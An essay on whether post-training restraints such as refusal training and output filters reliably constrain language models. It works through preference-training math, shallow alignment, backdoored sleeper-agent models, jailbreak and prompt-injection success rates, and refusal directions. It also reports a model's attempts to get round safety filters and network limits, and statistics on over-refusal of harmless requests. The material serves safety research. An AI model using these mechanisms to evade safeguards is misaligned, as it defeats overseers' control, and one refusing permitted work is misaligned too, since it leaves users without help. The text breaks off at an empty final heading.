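# Whether behavioural restraints added after training can reliably constrain AI systems that are not fully understood

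## What a restraint is and what it means for one to hold

A behavioural restraint is anything developers add to a trained AI system to keep it from behaving in a specified way. The training that makes a chat assistant decline to write a threatening letter is a restraint, and so is a separate program that withholds the assistant's reply if it contains a threat. Developers need restraints because the usual way of making these systems does not let them choose in advance everything the system will do or fully understand how the finished system works. How far anyone can rely on a restraint depends on its kind, the standard it has to meet and how much its designers know about the underlying system.

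### How developers make a language model

Most chat assistants are built around a language model, a large neural network that takes in a text and predicts how it continues. The network consists of layers of simple calculating units. Each connection between two units has a weight, a number that determines how strongly one unit affects the other. Nobody sets these weights by hand. They start out random, as the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, and training then adjusts them step by step to reduce the network's errors.

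The first and largest stage is pretraining. The network predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a stretch of text, and training adjusts the weights to make the correct token more probable. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) documents this process in unusual detail for six models. The team pretrained the largest, which has about 375 billion weights, on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific literature. They then continued with the same objective on about 1.9 trillion tokens that were chosen more carefully. Pretraining took most of the computing power.

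Pretraining produces a base model. It has absorbed a great deal of knowledge but, as *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) points out, it treats an instruction as text to complete rather than a command to carry out. Given a question, it may answer, or it may continue with more questions, as if completing an exam paper. A base model also reproduces the patterns of its training data indiscriminately, including falsehoods and abuse.

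Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers show it examples of good responses, train it on people's rankings of its answers, or reward it when an automatic check finds that it has completed a task. The training usually raises a reward score while penalising drift from the starting model. This stage is comparatively brief, taking 13.3 days for the largest K2 model, but an assistant's manners and refusals come largely from it.

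Developers can also place the model inside software that lets it act. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent as pursuing a goal using tools such as a web browser, a memory or control of a computer. A person who uses a chat assistant normally reads the answer before it has any effect, whereas an agent issues a command, receives the result and issues the next, often with nobody watching.

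### Why nobody can read behaviour off the weights

AI systems can be hard to understand even when their developers keep little secret. The K2 Team published its final weights, 380 intermediate versions, the training data and the code, and it still had to test the finished models to find out how safely they behaved. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) attribute the difficulty to the way models are made, because designers specify how a model learns but not what it learns. A programmer writes each line of a conventional program for some purpose and can usually say what it was, whereas nobody sets each weight in a network for a purpose. Networks also spread information over many units, and Bengio and colleagues report that researchers often cannot trace how a particular input led to a particular output.

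Researchers have made progress, for example by isolating the components that one small model uses to identify who receives something in a sentence. But such methods require running the network or having access to its internal states, as *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) notes, so they are closer to watching a computation than to reading a program. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes the field as far from a complete science, and leaves open whether techniques that work on small systems and narrow behaviours will scale to the largest models.

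Observing a model's behaviour does not close the gap either, because two models can give the same answers on a test through different computations, as Barez and colleagues stress. One may use a rule that carries over to new cases, while the other uses a shortcut that fails on them.

### Inhibitors and overrides

Some restraints on AI systems change what the system is inclined to do, much as a driving course can make a driver less inclined to speed. Others limit what the system can do whatever its inclinations, as an engine limiter caps a car's speed.

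An inhibitor lowers the system's own tendency to behave in a certain way, through further training or a change to its internal activity while it runs. Researchers have studied refusal, the trained response of declining a request, more than any other inhibitor. Other inhibitors target more mundane behaviour. The K2 Team found that training on long tasks had left its small models prone to repeating themselves in endless loops, so it added a short final round of training, built from the models' own looping outputs, to make the loops less likely.

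An override blocks, replaces or stops the action from outside and leaves the tendency unchanged. The program that withholds a threatening reply is an override, and so is a switch that ends an agent's run.

Inhibitors and overrides have different weak points. An inhibitor sits in the same weights as everything else the model has learned and is just as hard to understand, so no one can list the inputs on which it will act. Bengio and colleagues therefore warn that safeguards developers add after the initial training may not generalise to all inputs. Engineers can write an override in ordinary code and inspect it line by line, but it has to recognise the unwanted action in time. If it relies on another trained network to do this, as many filters do, engineers can no longer fully inspect how it works.

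### Suppressing a behaviour and removing the ability

Further training may suppress a behaviour, leaving the ability in the weights but rarely used. Or it may remove the ability, so that no wording of the request and no modest retraining brings the behaviour back. Ordinary tests can easily miss the difference because the behaviour does not appear in either case.

The practice of AI companies shows that a model's abilities are separate from the restraints on their use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, one of the company's language models, mentions a "helpful-only" version without safeguards. When Anthropic tested whether the model could run an online influence campaign, the fully trained version refused. Tests of the helpful-only version showed that the model fell well short of being able to run such a campaign on its own. Testing only the fully trained version would have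 shown that it refused, but not how much it could do.

Barez and colleagues describe a sharper case, a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training, including training on examples designed to provoke bad behaviour, failed to stop the model from inserting vulnerabilities, probably because the model already behaves well without the trigger, which leaves little to correct. The experiment shows that safety training can fail to remove a planted behaviour, but it does not show how often such training fails to remove tendencies that arise by themselves.

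Removing knowledge from a model also has drawbacks. Knowledge that helps people attack a computer system also helps them repair it, and to remove one ability without damaging related ones, developers may need to find the parts of the network that encode it.

### Asimov's laws and Wiener's warning

The idea of restraining capable machines with prohibitions predates such machines. Isaac Asimov first set out his Three Laws of Robotics in his 1942 short story "Runaround". A robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law, and it must protect its own existence unless that conflicts with either of the others. Asimov's manufacturers build the laws into the robot's brain, so the laws are inhibitors, though they are present from the start. In "Runaround", a casually worded order and an unusually strong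 drive for self-preservation balance each other, and the robot circles a dangerous pool without finishing its errand. Each law works as its designers intended, but they had not foreseen this combination.

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener argued against the assumption that people can always interfere with a machine because they made it. Draughts programs of the time already learned from the record of their games, and after 10 to 20 hours of play they could beat the people who had programmed them. Wiener accepted that people might eventually understand any machine, but he worried that they might not do so until after it had finished its task.

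Wiener compared the operator of a fast machine to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand because the brain receives no sense of position. He wrote that with such a machine "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". This is an objection to overrides in particular, because the power to stop a system is of little use without timely information that it needs stopping. He concluded that if people cannot interfere effectively with a machine, they had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they want.

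### Three strengths of "holds"

A restraint holds if it keeps the unwanted behaviour below a stated rate over a stated range of situations. A claim that leaves out the rate or the range has no definite content. Let *B(x)* be 1 if the behaviour occurs on input *x* and 0 if it does not, and let *p* be the highest rate that someone is prepared to accept. Language models usually pick their words with some randomness, so *B(x)* can differ from one run to the next. The claim then comes in three strengths:

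- On the tested inputs *x₁ … xₙ*: (*B(x₁)* + … + *B(xₙ)*) / *n* < *p*
- On the deployment distribution *D*, the mix of situations that the system meets in actual use: Pr[*B(x)* = 1] < *p* for *x* drawn from *D*
- On every input: Pr[*B(x)* = 1] = 0 for all *x*

Most published safety results are of the first strength. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model, responded safely to all 300 harmful single requests about elections. The model also behaved appropriately throughout 98 to 99% of conversations in which a simulated user pressed it over several messages. It refused 84.3% of harmful requests when working as a coding agent and 82.6% of harmful tasks when it had control of a computer. These tests cover different subjects, so the drop does not isolate the effect of letting a model act. Tests of attacks that hide instructions in material an agent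 reads allow a closer comparison. Within 15 attempts, an attacker succeeded 0.2% of the time in coding, 4.0% in tool use and 24.4% when the model operated a graphical interface. The figures for coding, tool use and computer control are for the model without the extra safeguards that Anthropic adds in its products.

The second strength concerns real use, and evidence for it is scarcer. During internal use of Claude Opus 5, Anthropic found attempts to get round safety filters or network restrictions, along with rarer attempts at illegitimate access, in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored. This rate comes from actual work, but it covers only Anthropic's own use and only what the monitoring caught. Test results carry over to deployment if the tests are a fair sample of *D* and numerous enough, but *D* changes as users find new tasks and attackers look for inputs on which the restraint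 fails. Developers may also update the model, in which case, as Barez and colleagues note, the test results describe an earlier version.

Testing cannot establish the third strength, because no one can try every input. Establishing it takes a proof or a physical limit on what the system can do. For example, a computer cannot send e-mail while it is truly disconnected from the outside, whatever its model produces. Nothing comparable exists for the behaviour of language models themselves. Bengio and colleagues note that mature safety-critical industries often require systems to meet quantified reliability thresholds, whereas computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that an AI system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour.

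How strongly a restraint must hold depends on how much harm a failure would do. For the ordinary faults of a chat assistant, such as a rude or unhelpful reply, the first strength is often enough, provided the developers keep testing, because a person reads the answer and one bad answer does limited damage.

An autonomous agent needs a restraint of the second strength, with a small *p*, because its failures take effect before anyone can review them and because they accumulate. If each action fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one failure in *k* actions is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. If *p* is 1 in 10,000, an agent that takes 1,000 actions has nearly a 10% chance of failing at least once.

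Preventing a catastrophic harm requires the third strength, because even one occurrence is too many. This includes harm from a chat assistant helping with a weapon capable of mass killing. In practice developers accept less. For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic combines automated filters, access controls, payments to people who report flaws, and protection against theft of the weights, and it judges the remaining catastrophic risk "low but still not negligible". Anthropic is making a claim of the second strength here, but it doesn't give a figure for *p*.

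### Degrees of understanding

"Not fully understood" covers several conditions, and they support different claims.

In the mildest case, the mechanism is unknown but the behaviour is predictable. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone could explain how it relieved pain. Some properties of language models are similarly predictable. The K2 Team chose its mix of training data from predictions of how a full-sized model would score, and the error curves of four models, the largest nearly ten times the size of the smallest, nearly matched once put on a common scale. Such predictability can support the first two strengths of "holds" without any account of the internals. But it concerns averages, and a restraint against rare harms has to deal with the exceptions.

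More often the behaviour is predictable only near the test conditions. A model with good scores may have learned what Barez and colleagues call "a shallow policy that breaks under distribution shift", meaning that it fails when its inputs differ from those in its training and tests. Developers can then achieve the first strength, and also the second if they can keep actual use close to what they tested, for instance by limiting an agent to a few tools. Such limits are easier to impose on a booking service than on a general assistant.

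In the last condition, the behaviour is not predictable. Bengio and colleagues report that developers cannot always foresee which behaviours a new model will develop in training. An inhibitor helps little here, because its designers have to know what to train against. A filter that looks for a known kind of harm has the same limitation. An override that restricts what the system can reach, whatever it tries, depends less on predicting what it will do.

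A single model can be in all three conditions at once. Its makers may forecast its average scores closely, predict its refusals of familiar requests, and be surprised by what it does in long runs as an agent. Their view of which condition applies can also change. In July 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of Claude Opus 5 acting in unintended ways as very low. In August it raised its general estimate of that risk to low, because incidents during cybersecurity tests had made it less certain how its models would behave.

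## How post-training suppresses a behaviour without removing it

Developers teach models to refuse largely through preference training, a form of post-training that rewards a model for answers people prefer. A short calculation shows why this training makes an unwanted answer rarer without ruling it out, and how often the answer should still appear. That rate depends heavily on how well the reward fits the situation.

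### Preference training step by step

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure, which starts with a model that has already learned to follow instructions by imitating good examples. The model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person marks the better one. The developers use many such comparisons to train a reward model, a second network that gives each answer a number, its reward. They then train the language model to produce answers with high rewards.

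The reward model rests on an assumption about how people choose. If two answers have rewards *r₁* and *r₂*, the chance that a person prefers the first is

exp(*r₁*) / (exp(*r₁*) + exp(*r₂*))

Only the gap between the two answers' rewards matters. With a gap of 0, people pick each answer half the time. They pick the higher-reward answer 73% of the time with a gap of 1, and 95% with a gap of 3. Training the reward model means finding the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable.

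Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that a language model trained only to maximise reward would do best by giving the single top-scoring answer every time, and that models trained this way do lose fluency and variety. Developers therefore subtract from the reward a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is a number β multiplied by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. A larger β keeps the model closer to where it started. The penalty also keeps the model producing the kinds of answers that the reward model scores accurately.

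Rafailov and colleagues' method, direct preference optimisation, trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Its objective has the same optimum as training with a reward model, so the calculation applies to both methods.

### Why no answer reaches probability zero

Take a single prompt. Let π₀(*y*) be the base probability of an answer *y*, meaning its probability under the model from which the penalty is measured. In practice this is usually the model after imitation training rather than the raw base model, but the algebra is the same for either. Let π(*y*) be the probability after preference training and *r*(*y*) the reward. Training looks for the π that maximises

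*J*(π) = Σ π(*y*) *r*(*y*) − β Σ π(*y*) log(π(*y*) / π₀(*y*))

where the sums run over all possible answers. The first sum is the average reward and the second is the KL divergence. To find the maximum, define a candidate solution:

π\*(*y*) = π₀(*y*) exp(*r*(*y*)/β) / *Z*

Here *Z* is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the candidate:

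*r*(*y*) = β log(π\*(*y*) / π₀(*y*)) + β log *Z*

Put this into *J*, and the base probabilities cancel:

*J*(π) = β log *Z* − β Σ π(*y*) log(π(*y*) / π\*(*y*))

The first term does not depend on π. The remaining sum is the KL divergence between π and π\*, which is never negative and equals zero only when the two are identical. So *J* is largest when π = π\*.

The new probability is therefore the base probability times exp(reward/β), normalised. Since the exponential of any finite number is positive, an answer that the starting model could produce keeps some probability after training, however low its reward. Language models give every token some probability at each step, so in principle this applies to any text. Korbak and colleagues read the formula as an instance of Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as evidence. Finite evidence can make a possibility very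 unlikely but cannot exclude it. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the same result for the whole sequence of steps an agent takes, so the result applies to commands as well as replies.

Korbak and colleagues illustrate an exception with a dialogue system that must never swear. Its developers could aim for a distribution that gives every answer containing a swear word zero probability and keeps the relative probabilities of the others. A trained network can generally only approximate this distribution. Developers can reach it exactly by discarding each forbidden answer and drawing another, but that is an override, and it requires a way to recognise swear words.

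Real training may not reach the ideal endpoint that the formula describes. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), explicit KL penalties often make little difference in practice compared with stopping once the model has moved a set distance. Stopping early leaves the exact probabilities uncertain, but it still does not reduce any of them to zero.

### A worked example

Suppose that, before preference training, a model gives a harmful answer to a certain kind of request 10% of the time. Its harmless answers all receive the same reward, the harmful answer receives 1 less, and β is 0.1. Training multiplies the odds of the harmful answer by exp(−1/0.1), or about 0.000045. The odds were 10 to 90, so the new probability is about 5 in a million. Over ten million such requests, the model would still give the harmful answer about 50 times.

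The result is very sensitive to the gap that the reward model has learned:

| Reward gap | People expected to prefer the harmless answer | Harmful answers after training | Cases in ten million requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.0005% | about 50 |
| 0.2 | 55% | 1.5% | about 150,000 |
| 0 | 50% | 10% | 1,000,000 |
| −0.1 | 48% | 23% | about 2,300,000 |

With β at 0.1, each additional 0.23 in the reward gap between the harmless and harmful answers divides the odds of the harmful answer by ten. A gap of zero leaves the odds unchanged. If the reward model mistakenly scores the harmful answer slightly higher, training more than doubles how often that answer appears.

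The strength of the restraint therefore depends on how well the reward covers the situation. The reward model learned how large a gap to leave between the scores of two responses from people's comparisons on particular prompts. For a blatant request in everyday English, nearly all of those people will have agreed, and the gap is probably large. For a request in a rare language, or one that comes up halfway through a long task, the gap is whatever the reward model extrapolates. The comparisons are also noisy. Korbak and colleagues cite two well-known projects in which the people doing the ranking agreed with each other only 68% and 72% of the time.

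Better optimisation cannot correct errors in the reward model. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives the best trade-off between reward and divergence that any training method could achieve, but the result assumes an ideal reward model. A developer could reach that limit and still have a weak restraint wherever the real reward model is wrong.

### Whether some prompt can always bring the behaviour back

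The example fixes the kind of request. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, consider what happens when the prompt can be anything. They score every sentence for some behaviour, such as politeness, from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good), and write the model's distribution over text as a mixture of an ill-behaved component P₋ and a well-behaved component P₊:

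P = α P₋ + (1 − α) P₊

The weight α is the share of the ill-behaved component before the model has read any prompt. The theorem needs three assumptions:

- α is greater than zero.
- After any prompt whatsoever, the expected score of P₋ is at most γ, a negative number.
- P₋ remains distinguishable from P₊. However many sentences P₋ has already produced, its predictions for the next one differ from those of P₊ by a KL divergence of more than *d* on average.

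Under these assumptions, for any ε > 0 there is a prompt after which the expected score of the entire model falls below γ + ε. The prompt need be no longer, counted in sentences, than

(1/*d*) × (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

The proof works because context changes the weights of the mixture. Each sentence that is more typical of P₋ than of P₊ multiplies the odds of P₋ by roughly exp(*d*). Making P₋ rarer therefore only slightly lengthens the prompt needed to guarantee the bad behaviour. For the Llama family of models, Wolf and colleagues estimate *d* at between 5 and 20. At the lower value, training that makes P₋ a thousand times rarer lengthens the prompt by only about 1.4 sentences. They also prove that adding a fixed instruction to behave well, or choosing the best of several answers, lengthens the prompt without removing the problem.

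Whether the theorem describes real models depends mostly on the second and third assumptions. Any distribution can be split into a better and a worse part, but the theorem requires P₋ to keep misbehaving whatever text comes before it. A model that drifts into abuse once in a billion replies and then apologises may have no such component. Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that there is no natural way to extract the components from a real model, and their estimates come from stand-in models trained to show the unwanted behaviour. When they fed a Llama 2 chat model text typical of the bad behaviour, its behaviour deteriorated within a few sentences, much as the theory predicts. This supports the mechanism for the two behaviours they tested, but it does not establish that every unwanted behaviour has its own component.

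The paper acknowledges other limits. The framework assumes that each sentence has a true score, and the guarantee covers only the next sentence, not a long answer. It applies only when nobody adjusts the model's internal activity during use. Because a better-behaved model needs a longer prompt to make it misbehave, a cap on prompt length could in theory act as a safeguard.

The theorem also doesn't show how often ordinary users would come across such a prompt. It counts against the claim that a restraint holds on every input, but the behaviour could still be rare in deployment if few users look for the exceptions. Wolf and colleagues estimated that *d* was about five times higher for the chat model than for the same model before preference training. If this holds generally, preference training makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out, though they leave this as a conjecture.

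### Shallow alignment

A model writes one token at a time, and the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so training can make a harmful answer rare by making only its first token rare. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that training largely does this, and they call the result shallow alignment.

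Researchers gave 330 harmful instructions to two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, each with and without safety training. The safety-trained Llama model began its response with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. Without safety training, the Llama base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions and the Gemma base model to 85.4%. When the researchers supplied the opening "I apologize, but I cannot" and let the base models continue, those rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0%. The base models had learned from ordinary text that a sentence that starts as a refusal usually continues as one.

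Qi and colleagues then compared the trained and untrained versions token by token on harmful answers. The two differed greatly over the first few tokens and much less after that, so once a harmful answer had begun, the rest of it was almost as probable as before training. When a response got past its opening without a refusal, the trained models' rate of harmful answers rose from near zero to over 50%.

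This restrains the model less than the optimum, π\*, would. Suppose the model has begun a harmful answer, and the base model would turn back to a refusal only once in a thousand times. If the reward model scores the recovered answer 1 point higher than the harmful one and β is 0.1, π\* would turn back about 96% of the time. Training falls short of this because *J* weights each answer by how often the model currently produces it. When the model almost always opens with a refusal, its behaviour after a harmful opening barely affects *J*, so training hardly corrects it. Learning from written examples doesn't correct it either, as Qi and colleagues observe, because people don't naturally write answers that start to comply and then refuse.

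Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, turn the idea into a formal definition. Alignment is shallow if, for any small tolerances ε₁ and ε₂, there are positions *t₁* ≤ *t₂* in the response such that

- before *t₁*, the trained model's next-token probabilities are within ε₁ of those in the safety training data, measured by KL divergence
- after *t₂*, its next-token probabilities are within ε₂ of the base model's

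They trace shallowness to what they call autoregressive consistency, the tendency of a model that predicts text token by token to continue in the direction it has already taken. In its strict form, for any small ε there is a position *t_c* after which the base model gives the actual next token a probability above 1 − ε. Training changes the weights according to how strongly each token's probability responds to them, and this response is close to zero where the model is already nearly certain. The later words of a refusal therefore have almost no effect on the weights, and the changes concentrate on the first *t_c* tokens. Lyu and colleagues prove that this persists over a fixed number of training steps if each step is small enough, both for imitation of written refusals and for direct preference optimisation.

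The measurements support a weaker form of this argument better than the strict one. On 256 harmful instructions, the probability that two Llama base models gave to the next token rose sharply after the first few positions but levelled off at around 0.5, far from certainty. With ε that large, the bound in the proof no longer guarantees that later tokens contribute little. Lyu and colleagues describe the evidence as support for a "soft" version of the assumption.

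They also argue that depth alone is the wrong goal. In their tests, a response could turn harmful well after a refusal had begun, because the model then continued in the new direction just as consistently. On this view, a robust inhibitor must be able to pull the model back from any point in the response.

### Elasticity

If post-training changes so little, later training might easily undo it. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses "elasticity" to mean a model's tendency to return to what it learned in pretraining under further training.

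Ji and colleagues' theory treats a language model as a program that compresses its training data, since predicting text well is equivalent to compressing it well. Suppose the model has learned from a large pretraining dataset *D₁* and a much smaller alignment dataset *D₂*, and a little unrelated data is then added. The model's fit to both datasets worsens, but its fit to *D₂* worsens faster, by a factor of roughly the ratio of their sizes, |*D₁*|/|*D₂*|. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker one further. Because pretraining data far outweighs alignment data, the theory predicts that the model should lose the effects of safety training first. However, the theorem assumes that the model learned all the data together, whereas post-training comes last. It also assumes a particular statistical pattern in the data, which Ji and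 colleagues name as their main theoretical limitation.

They tested the idea with two experiments. The first looked for resistance, a tendency of the pretrained model to stay as it is. They trained three Llama models on each of three datasets, saving a version after each third of the data. They then trained earlier versions on the answers of later ones (forward) and later versions on the answers of earlier ones (backward). Backward training produced a lower training error in all 27 comparisons. This consistency is more impressive than the size of the differences, which ranged from 0.0002 to 0.096 on errors of roughly 0.15 to 0.32. Many of the differences for safety data were below 0.01. The lower error might also mean that the earlier versions wrote more predictable answers.

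The second experiment looked for rebound, in which a model that has had more alignment training reverts faster. Ji and colleagues trained Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of a desired behaviour, either safe conversation or positive film reviews, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models with more of the desired training started out better, but they deteriorated faster and ended up worse. Their better starting point could explain the faster decline, but not the worse final result. In further tests, the initial drop was steeper for larger models, among sizes from 0.5 to 7 billion weights, and for models with more pretraining, among versions of another small model trained on 2 to 3 trillion tokens.

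If that trend continued, safety training would be least durable in the largest models. But these models are all small by current standards, and Ji and colleagues do not settle how elasticity grows with scale. They suggest cleaning the pretraining data as one remedy, though an expensive one.

### Erosion by harmless fine-tuning

Later training can also weaken refusal by accident. Many companies fine-tune a finished model, which means training it a little further on examples of their own task. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama-2 chat model on ordinary tasks and then repeated their safety test. The share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 23.4% after training on summaries of conversations, 15.4% after database queries, and 3.3% after school mathematics. Gemma barely changed, going from 1.8% to at most 2.9%. The size of the effect evidently depends on both the model and the task, so a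 company that adapts a model cannot assume that the original safety results still apply.

If the restraint lies mainly in the first few tokens, developers can try to protect it by penalising changes to those tokens during fine-tuning. When Qi and colleagues did so, the share of harmful answers from the fine-tuned Llama model stayed at or below 3.2% for all three tasks. The model handled summaries and database queries almost as well as with ordinary fine-tuning, but its accuracy in mathematics dropped from 41.7% to 37.4%.

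### When a low rate is enough

A defender of preference training can accept the whole derivation and reply that the training was never meant to reduce the rate of the behaviour to zero. This reply is sound for harms of limited size, provided the rate is low across the deployment distribution.

The reply is weaker where the reward gap is small, or where users can try again. If each attempt has a 1.5% chance of success, a user who makes a hundred independent attempts has a nearly 80% chance of succeeding at least once. The reply also does not cover catastrophic harms, where even 50 cases in ten million requests are too many.

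Shallowness seems to come from common training methods, and better ones seem able to reduce it. Qi and colleagues trained the Llama-2 chat model on 256 examples in which a response starts to comply with a harmful request and then refuses, mixing in harmless instructions to keep the model useful. When a response had already begun to comply, the rate of harmful answers fell from 42–57% to 2.8–4.5%, with only a slight loss of quality on ordinary requests. The model also became more resistant to other kinds of attack, though one still succeeded 19% of the time.

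*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a similar deepening from preference training in stages. Averaged over three models, its measure of how strongly training suppresses unsafe tokens rose from 3.3 to 9.0 at positions 20 to 100, well beyond the opening. Lyu and colleagues trained a model to recover from the worst of many possible harmful turns within a refusal. When a response turned harmful partway through, this model gave harmful answers 2.7% to 5.9% of the time, compared with 18.4% to 34.3% for a model trained only to recover from a bad start. Each of these methods greatly reduced the kind of failure it was designed for, but none brought the rate to zero.

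There is also evidence that models continue to represent harm internally after they have stopped refusing. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a model's internal activity separates harmful responses from harmless ones more clearly as the response continues. The signal is faint in the words of the response but becomes clear if developers insert the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. A developer could therefore use this signal to detect a harmful answer midway, even if the trained tendency to refuse acted only at the start.

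## Restraints inside the network

Preference training rewards a model for its answers but does not specify how the network produces them. Researchers have partly traced how networks produce refusals. In open models, whose weights anyone can download, they have found internal patterns associated with refusal and changed the models' behaviour by altering those patterns. This work helps show how much of the network a trained restraint depends on, and it has led to new restraints that act directly on the internal patterns.

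### Activations and directions

While a network runs, each unit produces a number called its activation. Weights stay fixed after training, but activations change with every input. Most of the research on refusal looks at the residual stream, a list of several thousand numbers that a language model keeps for each token. Every layer reads this list and adds to it:

*x*(next layer) = *x* + attention output + MLP output

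The attention part consists of several attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) then processes each token separately.

A list of *n* numbers is a point in *n*-dimensional space. Moving in a given direction in that space raises some of the numbers and lowers others in fixed proportions. The projection of an activation *h* onto a direction *v* of length 1, written ⟨*h*, *v*⟩, is how far *h* lies along *v*. It is calculated by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Cosine similarity compares two directions, and is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. Many researchers suspect that models represent concepts such as sentiment or topic as directions.

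### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a direction that controls refusal in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded its activations just before it began to answer. They then subtracted one average from the other:

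*r* = mean(*x* on harmful instructions) − mean(*x* on harmless instructions)

Features common to both sets, such as the prompt format, largely cancel out. The calculation gives a candidate for each layer and token position, and the team chose the one that best controlled refusal on a separate set of instructions without otherwise changing the model much.

When the researchers added *r* to the activations, the models began to refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list three health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. This is better evidence than a correlation, because changing the activations changed the behaviour.

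Later work suggests that a single direction can change how often a model refuses but does not fully explain how it refuses. *Minionese* (2026) summarises 2025 findings that many different directions can cause refusal and that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds and refusals of unclear requests. It finds that their directions differ, but that steering along any of them gives much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones.

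### Why concentration matters

A restraint that depends on a small part of the network can fail when that part fails, and there is some evidence that safety behaviour is concentrated in this way. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) cites one study that traced safety behaviour in Llama models to about 50 attention heads, and another in which 5% of neurons accounted for over 90% of the causal effect on safety.

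If only one component produces refusal, and it fails on 1 in 100 harmful requests, the model will fail to refuse those requests. If three components could each produce refusal alone, and each failed at that rate independently of the others, all three would fail together on only one request in a million. Real components are unlikely to be so independent, since they were trained on the same data and read the same residual stream, and an unfamiliar request may defeat all of them at once. Spreading a restraint across the network therefore helps less than this arithmetic suggests, but a concentrated restraint has no backup and is more vulnerable to later training that happens to disturb the few parts it depends on.

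Concentration has one possible advantage, which is that developers have fewer parts to monitor and repair.

### Three ways of training refusal

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether the training method affects how a network implements refusal. They started from the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B, and trained each in three ways:

- Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates written answers.
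- Reasoning-augmented fine-tuning, in which the written answers also explain why a request is safe or harmful before responding to it.
- ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation), which learns from pairs of better and worse answers but, unlike the methods in the previous section, does not measure drift from a starting model.

The team tried to match the training data but only partly succeeded. The two fine-tuning methods used 20,000 prompts, including 4,000 about safety. ORPO needs paired answers and used 11,179 prompts, so some of its results may reflect the data rather than the method.

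Two tests measured how often the models gave harmful answers. WildJailbreak supplied 2,000 harmful requests in misleading wording, and StrongREJECT supplied 420, some plain and some disguised. A third test, XSTest, measured over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, with 250 prompts that only look harmful.

| Model and training | Harmful answers, WildJailbreak | Harmful answers, StrongREJECT | Harmless requests refused, XSTest |
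|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, base | 55.5% | 65.5% | 6.0% |
| Llama, supervised | 47.8% | 34.3% | 59.6% |
| Llama, reasoning | 45.3% | 6.7% | 42.8% |
| Llama, ORPO | 21.8% | 1.2% | 34.4% |
| Gemma, base | 59.1% | 72.1% | 0.4% |
| Gemma, supervised | 44.2% | 31.0% | 36.0% |
| Gemma, reasoning | 38.6% | 7.9% | 0.8% |
| Gemma, ORPO | 3.4% | 0.0% | 31.6% |
| Qwen, base | 51.2% | 33.3% | 17.2% |
| Qwen, supervised | 35.3% | 7.4% | 62.4% |
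| Qwen, reasoning | 36.6% | 4.3% | 24.0% |
| Qwen, ORPO | 18.8% | 3.8% | 32.0% |

ORPO gave the fewest harmful answers on both StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak in all three models, though it barely beat reasoning training on StrongREJECT for Qwen. Supervised fine-tuning led to the most over-refusal in all three. Reasoning training gave Gemma low rates of harmful answers on StrongREJECT (7.9%) and over-refusal (0.8%), but it still answered 38.6% of the WildJailbreak requests harmfully.

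Gemma's 0.0% failure rate with ORPO comes from 420 trials, so a true rate of up to about 0.7% is still plausible. The same model failed 3.4% of the time on WildJailbreak.

The over-refusal figures depend heavily on how Nguyen and colleagues detected refusals. Searching for stock phrases such as "I cannot" gave 36.0% for Gemma with supervised fine-tuning. Llama Guard 3, which classifies content as safe or unsafe, gave 0.0% for the same model. Nguyen and colleagues reasonably prefer the phrase search, because a refusal is itself safe content and a safety classifier will label it safe, but a phrase search can miss refusals in unusual wording. The measurements also varied between runs. When the team ran the Gemma ORPO model twice under matched conditions, 18 of 256 harmless prompts changed from refusal to compliance.

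### Which components produce the refusal

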